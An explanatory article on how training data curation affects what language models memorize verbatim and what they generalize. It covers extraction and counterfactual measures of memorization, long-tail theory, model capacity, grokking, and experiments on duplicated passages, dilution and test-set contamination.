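# How training data curation affects what language models memorize and what they generalize

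## What do memorizing and generalizing mean, and how are they measured?

Training data curation means choosing which text a language model learns from, how often each piece appears and in what order. A language model is a neural network that takes some text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Curation affects whether the model can repeat its training text word for word, whether it can answer questions about the facts in that text, and how well it handles text it was not trained on. Some of the disagreement over how much language models "memorize" comes from measuring one of these abilities and reporting another.

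During training, the model predicts each next token of a text in turn, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the numerical weights inside the network, so that the correct token gets a higher probability next time. The models in this section have between about a hundred million and seventy billion parameters, and this number limits how much a model can store. The loss, which penalizes poor predictions, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. It is about 1.39 for a probability of 0.25 and about 0.11 for a probability of 0.9.

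Researchers also compute the loss on text kept out of training. This held-out loss is the standard check on whether the model has learned anything that applies beyond its training text. When training loss keeps falling while held-out loss rises, the model is overfitting. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes training, which reduces error on a finite dataset, from learning, which reduces expected error on the whole distribution the dataset came from. Training usually leads to learning in this sense, but not always.

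An epoch is one full pass through a dataset, and an exposure is one occurrence of a passage, or of a fact in any wording. Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, uses a very large body of text. Many developers follow it with a shorter stage on selected data, such as mathematics, code and reference works. Fine-tuning then uses a much smaller set of examples to teach the model to follow instructions or do a particular job. Developers often add reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. A model can memorize text at more than one stage. In their survey *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs*, Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) describe work on code models in which most text memorized during fine-tuning survived later reinforcement learning. There was little sign that the models memorized the reinforcement learning data itself.

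Curators have four choices to make about this text:

- **Deduplication** removes repeated documents or passages. The copies may be exact, near (a few words differ) or semantic (the same content in different words).
- **Repetition** sets how many exposures each piece gets. A curator can also leave the number of copies alone and add other data around them, which lowers the passage's share of training; this is dilution.
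- **Ordering** decides what comes early and what comes late.
- **Filtering** removes documents or tokens because of what they are about. The subject to keep out is the forget domain, and the subjects the model should still learn are the retain domain.

### Reciting, knowing and guessing

Take an invented biography from the website of an invented literary festival:

> Odile Varnham was born in Leeds in 1962. She worked as a paint chemist in Hull before she took up beekeeping. She lives in York with her husband and two children.

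Verbatim memorization is a model's ability to reproduce a training passage word for word when given the text before it. For example, a model may complete a paragraph from its training data exactly when given the opening "Odile Varnham was born in". The same model may fail when someone asks which city the beekeeper Odile Varnham comes from, because it has stored a sequence of words that it can reproduce only when given the original opening.

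Fact recall is answering a question correctly, however it is worded, using information learned in training. A model that never saw the festival's page could do this after training on an interview with Varnham and a magazine profile, even if it couldn't recite a sentence from either. Researchers test fact recall by asking for the fact in several wordings without including the answer in the prompt.

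A model with no trace of Varnham in its training data could still complete the last line, "She lives in York with her husband and", correctly, because thousands of author biographies end with a town, a spouse and two children. That is generalization, good performance on material that was not in the training data, but in a test of recitation it gives the same result as memorization. In *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) borrow a distinction from psychology between episodic memory, which holds the details of particular events, and semantic memory, which holds general knowledge such as grammar and facts. They would like models to have semantic memory without episodic memory.

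Generalization is usually the easiest of the three to measure, using held-out loss or scores on new tasks, as long as the held-out material is new. In a collection of news articles, Zhang and colleagues found test documents that were near-copies of training documents. One pair differed only in whether the web address began with "http" or "https". A good score on such a document may reflect memorization more than generalization.

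### The prefix test and its variants

The usual test for verbatim memorization comes from *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022). A string is extractable with k tokens of context if the training data contains a k-token prefix immediately followed by that string, and the model outputs exactly that string when prompted with the prefix. If the data contains "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model completes the first four words with the right number, the number is extractable with four words of context. In the paper's experiments, the continuation had to match for 50 tokens, roughly 25 to 37 words depending on the kind of text.

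This test uses greedy decoding, in which the model always emits the most probable next token. The test takes little compute and is repeatable, but it can miss a memorized passage because of a single token. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) shows a case in which a model reproduced the first 36 tokens of a continuation. The correct next token was only the second most probable, so greedy decoding chose a different one and never returned to the text. When the model instead drew tokens at random according to their probabilities, as chatbots commonly do, it had a 16.2% chance of producing the entire continuation.

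Hayes and colleagues therefore replace the yes-or-no result with a probability. The chance of generating a continuation exactly, p_z, is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it. The number of attempts n that someone needs in order to see the passage at least once with probability p is then

n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − p_z)

If p_z = 16.2%, a user would need about 6 attempts on average to succeed, and 17 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success. Researchers can compute p_z without sampling, because one pass of the model over the known text gives all the token probabilities.

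A passage's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it falls quickly with length. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) point out that 50 tokens at 90% each give only about 0.5% overall, so even 0.1% for a 50-token passage is very high compared with ordinary prose. They count a passage as extracted if its probability is at least 0.1%.

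Exact matching also misses a recitation with a changed comma. The near-verbatim version of the test sets a tolerance, for instance five token edits (insertions, deletions or substitutions), and adds up the probabilities of all continuations within it. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from *The Great Gatsby* in which the greedy output differed slightly from the original and so failed the exact test. The exact text had a probability of 14.3%, and together with two close variants it had 35.8%. On Wikipedia passages, allowing near matches raised the share of extractable sequences for one 32-billion-parameter model from 1.42% to 2.57%.

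### Comparing models trained with and without a passage

None of these tests separates Varnham's birthplace from her two children. For that, one has to know what the model would have done had the passage not been in its training data. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, gave the comparison its formal shape, for models that assign labels to examples. For a training algorithm A, a dataset S and its i-th example, with input x and label y:

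mem(A, S, i) = Pr[model trained on S gives x the label y] − Pr[model trained on S without example i gives x the label y]

The probabilities are over the randomness of training, since two runs on the same data give slightly different models. Triantafillou and colleagues illustrate the formula with a picture of a cat mislabeled "chair". If 97 of 100 models trained with the picture answer "chair", and 2 of 100 trained without it do, the score is 0.97 − 0.02 = 0.95. For a correctly labeled, ordinary cat, the figures might be 0.99 and 0.96, and the score 0.03, because the other cats in the data are enough for a model to learn the label. Feldman treats a label as memorized when its score exceeds a fixed constant, such as 0.5. He also shows that the average score over a dataset equals, in expectation, the generalization gap, which is the difference between accuracy on training examples and accuracy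 on new ones.

Zhang and colleagues carried the formula over to language models by replacing "gives the right label" with the share of tokens in a document that the model predicts correctly. With invented numbers, Varnham's biography could come out like this:

| Passage | Accuracy with it in training | Accuracy without it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First two sentences, one copy on the web | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.53 |
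| Closing line about York | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.06 |
| Whole biography, one of 30 copies left out | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.03 |

Retraining a model for every passage would take too much computation, so Zhang and colleagues trained 400 small models, each on a random quarter of about two million documents. For each document, they compared the models trained on it with those that weren't. Carlini and colleagues chose the prefix test because training a large model hundreds of times is impractical.

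### Why the measure changes the verdict

In the last row of the table, every model can recite the biography, yet the counterfactual score is close to zero because removing one copy leaves 29 others. In real data, Zhang and colleagues found that among about 38,000 news articles with at least one near-duplicate, the score fell as the number of near-duplicates rose (a correlation of −0.39). But text with more copies is easier to extract. A curator who deletes 29 of the 30 copies could thus see extraction fall while the surviving copy's score rises. Both results would be correct, because the prefix test is about what can leak, while the counterfactual score is about what a particular document contributed.

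Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, found that two measures of memorization gave opposite results on the same training runs. They trained a model on strings from an artificial language with a known grammar and tracked three strings of different frequency. When a string counted as memorized once its loss fell below a fixed threshold, the most frequent string was memorized first, at epoch 6, and the other two followed at epochs 10 and 12. When the model was instead compared with one that had never seen the string, the order reversed. The comparison model's training data contained no copies of the string, so leftover copies cannot explain the reversal. The frequent strings shared more grammar rules with the rest of the data, so a model could predict them fairly well without having seen them. The paper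 compares this to an English speaker and a German speaker learning a German paragraph by heart, where the English speaker has to memorize more of it. The reversal did not hold for every language tested, but the measures also disagreed on natural text in several languages, including English, Chinese and Swahili.

The share of an extraction rate that comes from predictable text rather than memorization depends mostly on the length of the match. In Carlini and colleagues' 50-token test, a model from another family, trained on a different web collection, completed about 6% of the passages, compared with 40% for the similarly sized model that had trained on them. The gap can be much smaller for code. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) reports that a model completed 1.6% of Python functions from its training data near-verbatim, while a reference model completed 1.2%.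 Only 0.5% of the functions met the counterfactual criterion, which requires the first model to succeed and the reference model to fail.

In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) argue that any claim of memorization needs such a baseline. They compared 5,000 Wikipedia passages from a model's training data with 5,000 from entries dated after its training ended. For 10-token continuations, the model reproduced 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of the later ones, which it could not have memorized. At 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%. Counting shorter matches therefore gives a higher rate but weaker evidence of memorization. In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026) raises this objection to a study that reported up to 90% of a book as memorized. The study pooled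 matches as short as five words, and its prompts summarized the passages being tested. He accepts the study's unbroken runs of hundreds of words as genuine extraction.

A correction that needs no second model takes less computation. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh, 2026) checks whether a continuation is likely only after its own prefix or also after many unrelated ones, as "John Doe" might be. By that criterion, 55% to 90% of the sequences that earlier tests would label memorized in the largest models examined were merely common. That figure is probably too high, because a legal notice that a model has memorized from thousands of pages may also be likely after many prefixes, and the metric would then not count it as memorized. On 50 passages, few enough to make retraining feasible, the metric and the counterfactual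 score agreed fairly well (a correlation of 0.71).

Average memorization rates can also obscure large differences between books. In the 2025 study of books, Cooper and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B, an openly available model from Meta, had memorized about 0.6% of sequences sampled at random from a collection of nearly 200,000 books, but almost all of George Orwell's *1984*.

### What a failed extraction leaves open

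A model may have memorized a passage even if it returns something else when a tester prompts it with the opening. The prompt may have been too short. In experiments by Carlini and colleagues, a 6-billion-parameter model reproduced 33% of the test sequences when given 50 tokens of context and 65% when given 450. Greedy decoding may have departed from the passage at one token, or the output may have differed by a comma. Fine-tuning may also have taught a chatbot to answer in conversation instead of continuing a text, and Cooper notes that further fine-tuning can make the model produce such passages again.

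Even extensive sampling can miss text that a model has memorized. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues compared *The Da Vinci Code*, which was in the training data of Llama 3.1 70B, with a book by the same author published after the training cutoff. The highest probability that the model gave to any 50-token passage of the newer book's own prose was around 10⁻²¹, and they took this as the highest probability that a passage could get from predictability alone. Passages above that level covered 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but passages that a user could expect to obtain word for word within 100,000 attempts covered only 12.3%. The 68.5% figure depends on a single control book, but it is not very sensitive to the threshold. Raising the threshold by a factor of 100,000 reduced the coverage to 55.6%.

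A failed extraction therefore shows only that one prompt and one decoding method did not produce a match under one matching rule. Comparing the model with one that never trained on the passage, where such a model exists, gives a curator better evidence that the passage is gone. Neither method measures fact recall. A model that cannot produce a line of Varnham's biography may still answer that she comes from Leeds, having learned it from an interview in a beekeeping magazine.

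## Why do models memorize at all, and when do they generalize instead?

In Feldman's theory, a model that does not memorize rare examples does worse on new data. The theory explains why image classifiers often reach 95% to 100% accuracy on their training data, including mislabeled pictures, while getting only 50% to 80% of new pictures right. Machine learning courses, by contrast, usually present memorization as the opposite of generalization. They reason that a model that fits an odd or mislabeled example has learned a detail that will not recur, so a good training method should prevent it.

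### The long-tail theory

In Feldman's model, a dataset consists of n examples drawn at random from many subpopulations. Pictures of birds, for instance, divide into species, and each species into close-ups, birds in foliage and birds against the sky. A few subpopulations are common and a great many are rare, a pattern known as a long tail. The argument has five steps:

1. In a dataset of this kind, many subpopulations appear exactly once. Their examples are singletons.
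2. A model cannot work out a singleton's label from the rest of the data, so it can get the label right only by memorizing it.
3. If the subpopulation makes up about 1/n of all data, memorizing its one example helps, because new examples from it will keep turning up. If it is far rarer than that, memorizing gains almost nothing.
4. Nothing in a single example reveals which of these two cases applies.
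5. A training method that aims for the best accuracy must therefore memorize both the useful singletons and the useless ones.

Feldman turns this into a bound:

expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ₁ × (expected number of singletons the model gets wrong)

Here τ₁ is the expected share of all data that a subpopulation holds if it appeared once in the dataset. Feldman considers a case with 50,000 examples and 50,000 subpopulations, in which the i-th most common has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the examples are singletons, and τ₁ is about 0.47/n. With ten classes, a classifier that guessed the singletons' labels would get nine-tenths of them wrong. This would add 0.17 × 0.9 × 0.47, or about 7 percentage points, to an unavoidable error of about 15%.

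The harm from ignoring singletons depends on the tail, and is small if few subpopulations have frequencies near 1/n. The theory also assumes that the training method has no advance information about which subpopulations are common, and that learning one example improves predictions on others from the same subpopulation. It justifies memorizing a wrong label only when the example has no close neighbors in the data and the given label is still the most likely guess. The theory concerns only labels, so it does not require a model to be able to recite anything.

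Feldman found indirect support in differential privacy, a training method that formally limits how much any one example can change the model. On photographs of house numbers, a classifier trained this way reached 82.7% accuracy, compared with 92.8% for an ordinary one. The gap was smaller on handwritten digits, which vary less, with accuracies of 98% and 99.2%.

### Testing the theory on images

Feldman and Zhang (2020) tested this directly in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* by training 2,000 classifiers on random 70% subsets of ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. They used these classifiers to estimate Feldman's memorization score for each training picture, and about 32% of the pictures scored at least 0.3. Removing all of these memorized pictures lowered accuracy on new pictures by about 3.4 percentage points, a little more than the drop of about 2.6 points from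 removing the same number at random.

The theory also predicts that memorizing a single picture should help a model classify particular new ones. In CIFAR-100, a smaller collection, Feldman and Zhang found 1,015 pairs in which a memorized training picture raised accuracy on one test picture by at least 15 points. When they removed the training pictures in these pairs, overall accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52%. Almost all of the loss came from the 888 test pictures in the pairs, on which accuracy fell from 72.14% to 45.38%.

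Some of this benefit is an artifact of the test set, which partly rewarded recognizing a training picture. The strongest pairs were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same session. But more than 80% of the pairs were weaker, and most of these showed similar subjects from unrelated sets of photographs, as the theory predicts. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) proposes that memorization may also help by letting a model combine rare items it has memorized.

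### When a model must store irrelevant details

Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020) proved in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* that on some tasks an accurate model must store nearly everything about many of its training examples, not just their labels, which take up only a few bits.

In one of their tasks, each example is a list of yes-or-no features, and the model must say which cluster a new example belongs to. Each cluster fixes a few features and leaves the rest random. Suppose there are 10,000 features, of which a cluster fixes 100. One example from the cluster doesn't show which 100 are fixed, so the model has to keep information about most of the 10,000. A second example rules out about half of the random features, because the two examples disagree on them. After ten examples, only about 120 features could still be among the fixed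 100.

Brown and colleagues show that when a sizable share of the clusters are singletons, any learner close to the best possible accuracy must store information proportional to n × d, the size of the whole dataset, even though much of that information is irrelevant to the task. They prove a similar result for a simplified version of language modeling, in which the learner predicts the next symbol of a noisy string.

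The proofs hold for every training algorithm, but they assume that subpopulations are independent of each other. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that this is a significant simplification for language, where a text about one beekeeper helps a model predict a text about another. They expect weaker versions of the result to hold without this assumption. The bound also applies to the information a model contains, which may be more than anyone can extract. In their experiments on synthetic data, though, simple attacks on small classifiers recovered an average of over 97% of the singletons' bits.

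A learner needs to memorize less as examples accumulate. Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025) calculated the rate in *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*. In the yes-or-no task, the irrelevant information that a learner must store falls about fourfold with each additional example of a cluster. For clusters of points scattered around a center in a bell curve, it falls only in proportion to the number of examples, and more data is the only way to reduce it without losing accuracy. The extra examples have to differ from each other. Ten copies of one text share every irrelevant detail, so the learner can't tell from them which details it can drop.

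### How much a model can store

These results concern how much an accurate model needs to store. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much it can store, which is its capacity. They used the link between prediction and compression: a model that gives a text the probability p can encode that text in −log₂ p bits. They then compared the trained model with a reference model that stands in for general knowledge of the language:

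unintended memorization = bits needed with the reference model − bits needed with the better of the two models

If encoding Odile Varnham's festival biography takes 200 bits with the reference model and 50 with the trained model, the trained model has memorized 150 bits. The biography's predictable closing line adds little to that total. Morris and colleagues define generalization as what a model has learned about the general patterns behind the data.

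To measure capacity without any generalization, they generated sequences of 64 random tokens, each chosen from 2,048 possibilities. Every sequence carried 704 bits, and no sequence helped to predict another. They trained small models, with 100,000 to 20 million parameters, on more and more of these sequences. The models memorized small datasets completely, but beyond a certain dataset size the total amount memorized stopped growing, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.9 million parameters held about 25 million bits, enough for some 36,000 sequences. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. These figures are lower bounds, because training may not find the best use of the parameters. An earlier estimate, from synthetic biographies, was about 2 bits per parameter.

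Morris and colleagues then repeated the experiment on web text after removing all duplicates. Unintended memorization rose with the size of the dataset until the dataset reached the model's capacity, and then fell. Held-out loss got worse as the data approached capacity and improved quickly once the data exceeded it, a pattern called double descent. One explanation is that a model without room to store each text separately has to store what the texts share. Models trained on the largest datasets completed training passages no more often than unseen ones, so the apparent extraction was generalization.

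Today's models are far past this point. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters can hold about 29 billion bits. Morris and colleagues give the example of a model this size trained on 15 trillion tokens, which they put at about 7 terabytes, or 56 trillion bits. That is nearly 2,000 times the model's capacity. Divided evenly, its capacity is about a tenth of a bit per 50-token passage, while storing one passage exactly would take about 190 bits. The model could therefore hold at most one passage in 2,000, and only if it stored nothing else. This calculation extends a result from small models to one at least 400 times larger, but even if the capacity estimate were ten times too low, most of the text would not fit.

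Models therefore store training data selectively, which fits the finding that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized almost all of *1984* but very little of most books. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft et al., 2026) studied what a model keeps when it trains on a mixture of tasks. In the paper's theory, a feature's priority is the frequency of its task multiplied by how much the feature contributes to solving it. Small models learned a rare task each time it appeared, then forgot it while training on common ones. Larger models retained it between appearances. The researchers found the same pattern when they inserted new tasks into the pretraining data of language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters. Only the larger models learned the tasks that were both rare and complex.

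A model may also store a fact imprecisely. *The Cost of Compression* (Wang, Xu and Guo, 2026) considers unrelated facts with ten possible answers each, so storing one exactly takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. A 160-bit memory can store 48 of these facts without error. By the paper's formula, a learner that has to fit 96 facts into the same memory will get at least 26% of them wrong, even though it saw all of them in training. A wrong answer is therefore weak evidence that the fact was missing from the training data.

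### Grokking

Sometimes a model memorizes its data first and generalizes much later. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) named this delayed shift in *Grokking*. They trained a small network on half of the entries in a division table modulo 97 (arithmetic that wraps around at 97, as a clock does at 12) and tested it on the rest. The network got nearly all the training entries right within 1,000 steps, but it showed very little sign of generalizing before step 100,000 and needed close to a million steps to get the unseen entries right.

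The amount of data strongly affected the delay. When the network trained on 25% to 30% of the table in a task on combining permutations, removing 1% of the training data lengthened the time to generalize by 40% to 50%. With much more data, accuracy on seen and unseen entries rose almost together. For some operations, the network found no pattern in the time allowed. For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, it only memorized, even when it trained on 95% of the table.

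Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, attribute the shift to a difference in the parameter sizes that two mechanisms inside the network need. Training often includes weight decay, which penalizes large parameters. A memorizing mechanism needs larger parameters for each new example, but a general rule does not. Above some critical dataset size, the rule needs smaller parameters than memorization does, so further training strengthens the rule and weakens the memorizing mechanism. Generalization is delayed because the network learns the rule more slowly than it memorizes.

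Varma and colleagues confirmed two predictions of this account. A network trained on a dataset near the critical size generalized only partly, with 83% accuracy on unseen examples in one run. A network that had generalized went back to memorizing when they continued its training on a small enough dataset. But weight decay cannot be the whole explanation, because Power and colleagues had switched it off in their million-step run.

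In this account, only the number of distinct examples matters. A memorizing network needs nothing extra to fit a second copy of an equation, so copies would not push it toward the rule.

Whether grokking occurs in language models, which see most of their pretraining text only a few times, is less clear. *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) induced grokking on images, language and molecules and eliminated it on arithmetic, so the delay before generalization depends on the training setup as well as the data. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) reports that a language model's generalization kept improving after its training loss had leveled off. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues, 2026) objects that this result came from models tested after fine-tuning, with no held-out set to define the shift to generalization.

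Their own experiment used pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. In some pairs, the key phrase had appeared word for word in the training text. On five kinds of grammatical contrast, the models reached 80% accuracy on these pairs before they did on the others, and the gap narrowed with more training. The models were small (up to 130 million parameters), and the experiment covered only the first 2,000 steps. The control comparisons matched group size but not word frequency, which may explain some of the lag. The result is also compatible with ordinary gradual learning.

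### Rules and isolated facts

Grokking replaces memorization with a rule, so it can happen only when the data follow a rule. A model can't learn that Odile Varnham was born in Leeds by training on other people's biographies. Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, study data in which a rule determines most labels and the rest are random. They work out when a learner can both recover the rule and memorize the random labels. In their image experiments, methods with fixed features could improve at one only by getting worse at the other, while deeper networks, which learn their own features, largely avoided this trade-off.

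Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts*, divide the information that a model W holds about its training set S into three parts:

I(W; S) = I(W; Θ) + I(W; B | Θ) + I(W; K | Z̃)

The first part is information about the rules Θ, such as the rule that a father's mother is a grandmother. The second is information about the isolated facts B, which don't follow from the rules. The third is excess memorization, which is information about which facts, K, out of all the true facts Z̃, happened to be in the training set. All three take up the same limited capacity.

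According to the theory, a model needs a minimum amount of capacity for each isolated fact. Suppose a model accepts every true fact, and false candidates vastly outnumber true ones. To accept no more than one false candidate in 1,000, it needs at least log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, per fact. Learning rules well does not reduce this minimum, and it uses some of the same capacity.

Xu and colleagues tested the trade-off by training small models on invented relations. The training data always included every isolated fact, plus a varying number of facts derived from them by rules. The small and medium-sized ones among these models generally accepted the fewest false statements when the share of derived facts was intermediate. Raising the number of rules from 16 to 6,400 increased the errors at a given model size. Larger models were less affected by changes in the share of derived facts or the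 number of rules. The experiments did not measure the three kinds of information separately. The theory assumes that rules and isolated facts are independent, and it sets limits but does not predict how training will divide a model's capacity.

If the division is roughly right, curation can affect excess memorization the most, which a model can lose without losing knowledge about the world. Curators can also change how often each isolated fact appears, and so which facts a model is likely to retain. Including data that teaches a rule can reduce the number of facts a model has to store because, as Wang and colleagues point out, the model can then use one stored fact to answer several questions. But whatever data curators select, a model still has to use some of its capacity for each isolated fact it can recall.

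This distinction also limits filtering, which is less effective for facts that a model can infer from other facts. If a curator removes every text that gives or implies Varnham's birthplace, the model has no rule for working it out. Removing every text that names Carol as Alice's grandmother is less effective if other texts still say that Alice's father is Bob and that Bob's mother is Carol.

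## How does the number of copies of a passage affect whether a model can repeat it?

The more copies of a passage the training data contains, the more likely a model is to repeat it word for word. Models rarely recite text that appeared once, while text that appeared hundreds of times is often easy to extract. The number of copies needed varies, because larger models can recite a passage after fewer copies, and each copy has less effect in a larger training set.

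### Early measurements

Carlini and colleagues applied their prefix test to GPT-Neo, a family of models with up to 6 billion parameters, trained on an 825-gigabyte text collection called the Pile. A random sample of the Pile would contain almost no heavily repeated passages, so they drew equal numbers of sequences from many ranges of copy counts, up to about 900 copies. The share of sequences that a model could complete rose with the logarithm of the number of copies, so going from 5 copies to 50 would add about as many percentage points as going from 50 to 500. The share also rose with the logarithm of model size, and a tenfold increase in parameters added 19 percentage points.

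Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, counted how often training sequences appeared in text that models generated. On average, a sequence with 10 copies in the training data appeared about 1,000 times as often as a sequence with one. A model that had memorized its training data perfectly and only output random examples from it would produce the 10-copy sequence just 10 times as often. Real models produce repeated sequences far less often than this hypothetical model would, as Xiong and colleagues note, so the rate starts very low and climbs steeply. A thousandfold rise over a tenfold range means the rate grows with roughly the cube of the number of copies. If that held throughout the range, cutting 10 copies to 5 would reduce regeneration by almost 90%.

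The two curves differ in shape because the prefix test measures the share of passages a model repeats, which cannot exceed 100%, while Kandpal and colleagues measured how often a model produced a passage without being prompted with its opening.

Both studies relied on repetition already in the data, and heavily repeated web text is unusual. Much of it consists of software licenses and other boilerplate, which may be easy to predict for reasons other than repetition. For example, Carlini and colleagues found that T5, a family of models that fill in deleted words, memorized sequences with 138 to 158 copies more often than those with 159 to 196, because most of the first group consisted of blank space.

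### The Hubble experiment

Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Hubble* by choosing at random how many copies of each passage to insert. They trained eight models, one for each combination of size (1 or 8 billion parameters), amount of training text (100 or 500 billion tokens) and data version (with or without the inserted passages). Each model with insertions has a counterpart without them that trained on the same web text in nearly the same order, so differences between the two come from the insertions.

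The inserted material included 1,000-character passages from books and recent Wikipedia articles, invented biographies, chat logs and questions from standard tests. Most items were inserted 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, and those inserted 0 times served as controls. Each copy was inserted whole, as a separate document between two others. The web text had already been deduplicated, and Wei and colleagues also deleted 7,540 documents that overlapped with the inserted items, to keep the counts accurate. The copies together made up 0.08% of the smaller dataset and 0.016% of the larger one, and they did not lower the models' scores on general benchmarks.

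One way to detect memorization is to check whether a model's loss is lower on inserted passages than on controls. The table gives the chance that a randomly chosen inserted passage has a lower loss than a randomly chosen control, for passages from little-read books and models trained on 500 billion tokens. A score of 0.50 means the loss does not distinguish inserted passages from controls. The model in the last column was trained on none of the passages, so its scores show how far chance alone can move the result.

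| Copies | 1B model | 8B model | 8B model without the insertions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| 16 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| 64 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.55 |

A single copy had almost no effect on either model. The 8B model scored 0.54, hardly above the 0.52 of its counterpart that never saw the passages. Sixteen copies had a clear effect on the 8B model, and with 64 the loss separated inserted passages from controls almost perfectly. The 1B model needed 64 copies to match the 8B model's score with 16. On the invented biographies, the 1B model's score with 64 copies (0.93) was also close to the 8B model's with 16 (0.90). In these tests, a model eight times larger needed about a quarter as many copies. The shape of the network mattered less. Among 1B models with 8, 16 or 32 layers, the deeper ones memorized slightly more.

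### Dilution

The 100-billion-token and 500-billion-token training sets contained the same inserted copies, but the models trained on the larger set memorized less on nearly every test. Wei and colleagues conclude that the risk of memorization depends on how often a passage appears relative to the size of the training set.

Consider a passage of 250 tokens with 16 copies, which add up to 4,000 tokens:

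| | 100 billion tokens | 500 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Share of training data | 1 token in 25 million | 1 token in 125 million |
| Parameter updates during training | 48,000 | 238,500 |
| Average updates from one copy to the next | 3,000 | about 14,900 |

Updates on other text can undo part of what the model learned from the passage. In the larger run, five times as many of these updates come between one copy and the next, so the model can forget more. Wei and colleagues observed forgetting directly in other runs, where they stopped inserting passages partway through training and the models gradually lost them. The passage would need 80 copies in the larger dataset to make up the same share as 16 copies in the smaller one.

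The experiment used only two dataset sizes, so it cannot show that relative frequency is all that matters. A passage with 80 copies in the larger dataset might still be easier or harder to extract than one with 16 copies in the smaller. Adding text also dilutes a passage only if the new text doesn't contain more copies of it. A developer who collects five times as much of the web will probably collect more copies of a famous speech or a common license, and its share of the data may not fall at all. A passage from an obscure web page is more likely to be diluted. Commercial models also train on much more text than the experiment used. Wei and colleagues cite 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3, 30 times their larger dataset, so their copy counts don't carry over directly to such models.

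### Loss detects memorization before extraction does

The number of copies at which memorization appears also depends on the test. For the 8B model trained on 100 billion tokens, loss on Wikipedia passages was measurably lower after 4 copies. When Wei and colleagues instead gave the model the first 50 tokens of a passage and checked whether it produced the next 100 exactly, they found a difference only at 16 copies.

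Training can make a passage much more predictable without making it extractable. As a hypothetical example, suppose a few copies raise the average probability of each correct token from 0.4 to 0.5. The loss falls from 0.92 to 0.69, which is easy to detect over many passages. But to repeat 100 tokens under greedy decoding, the model has to rank the correct token first all 100 times, and at these probabilities it will almost certainly miss at least one.

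A few copies can also make a model favor a passage's exact wording. Wei and colleagues took pairs of sentences with the same meaning and inserted one from each pair into the training data. With as few as 4 copies, models began to give the inserted sentence a higher probability than its paraphrase.

### Copies of test questions

Developers compare models using standard sets of questions, and many of these are on the web with their answers. If a model has trained on the questions, its score may reflect memorization, a problem called test-set contamination.

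In the models trained on 100 billion tokens, a single copy of a question with its answer raised accuracy on three of the tests that Wei and colleagues inserted: PopQA, which asks about facts, and HellaSwag and PIQA, which test common sense. This is compatible with the finding that one copy barely changes the loss. A small change in probability can switch the model's answer when two answers were almost equally likely, and an average over a thousand or more questions can reveal changes too small to see in any one of them.

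The gain rarely extended to other questions from the same test. On questions with 0 copies, models trained on the contaminated data did no better than their counterparts, apart from small gains on PopQA and in some versions of HellaSwag. On WinoGrande, a test of what pronouns and blanks refer to, they did worse. WinoGrande questions come in pairs that differ by a few words and have opposite answers, as in this invented example:

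> Ana lent Bea an umbrella because ___ had two.
>
> Ana lent Bea an umbrella because ___ had none.

Wei and colleagues inserted only one question from each pair. The models then did worse on the other question than on questions they had never seen in any form, presumably because they had learned to associate the words the pair shared with an answer that was wrong for the other question. Changing the format also removed the benefit. When models trained on multiple-choice versions had to fill in the blank, more copies could even lower accuracy.

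Training on reworded questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, didn't help either. Even with the answers included in training, models still performed at chance on the original questions. This is weak evidence about larger models, because at 100 billion tokens even the 8B model scored barely above chance on MMLU without contamination.

One of the tests, ELLie, which covers sentences with omitted words, produced a misleading result. Models trained on the contaminated data got more than half of the questions right, even among those with 0 copies, while models trained without the insertions got almost none right. Many of the 0-copy questions shared their first sentence with questions that did have copies, so they had near-duplicates in the training data. Wei and colleagues therefore judged ELLie unusable for studying dilution.

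### Repetition in fine-tuning

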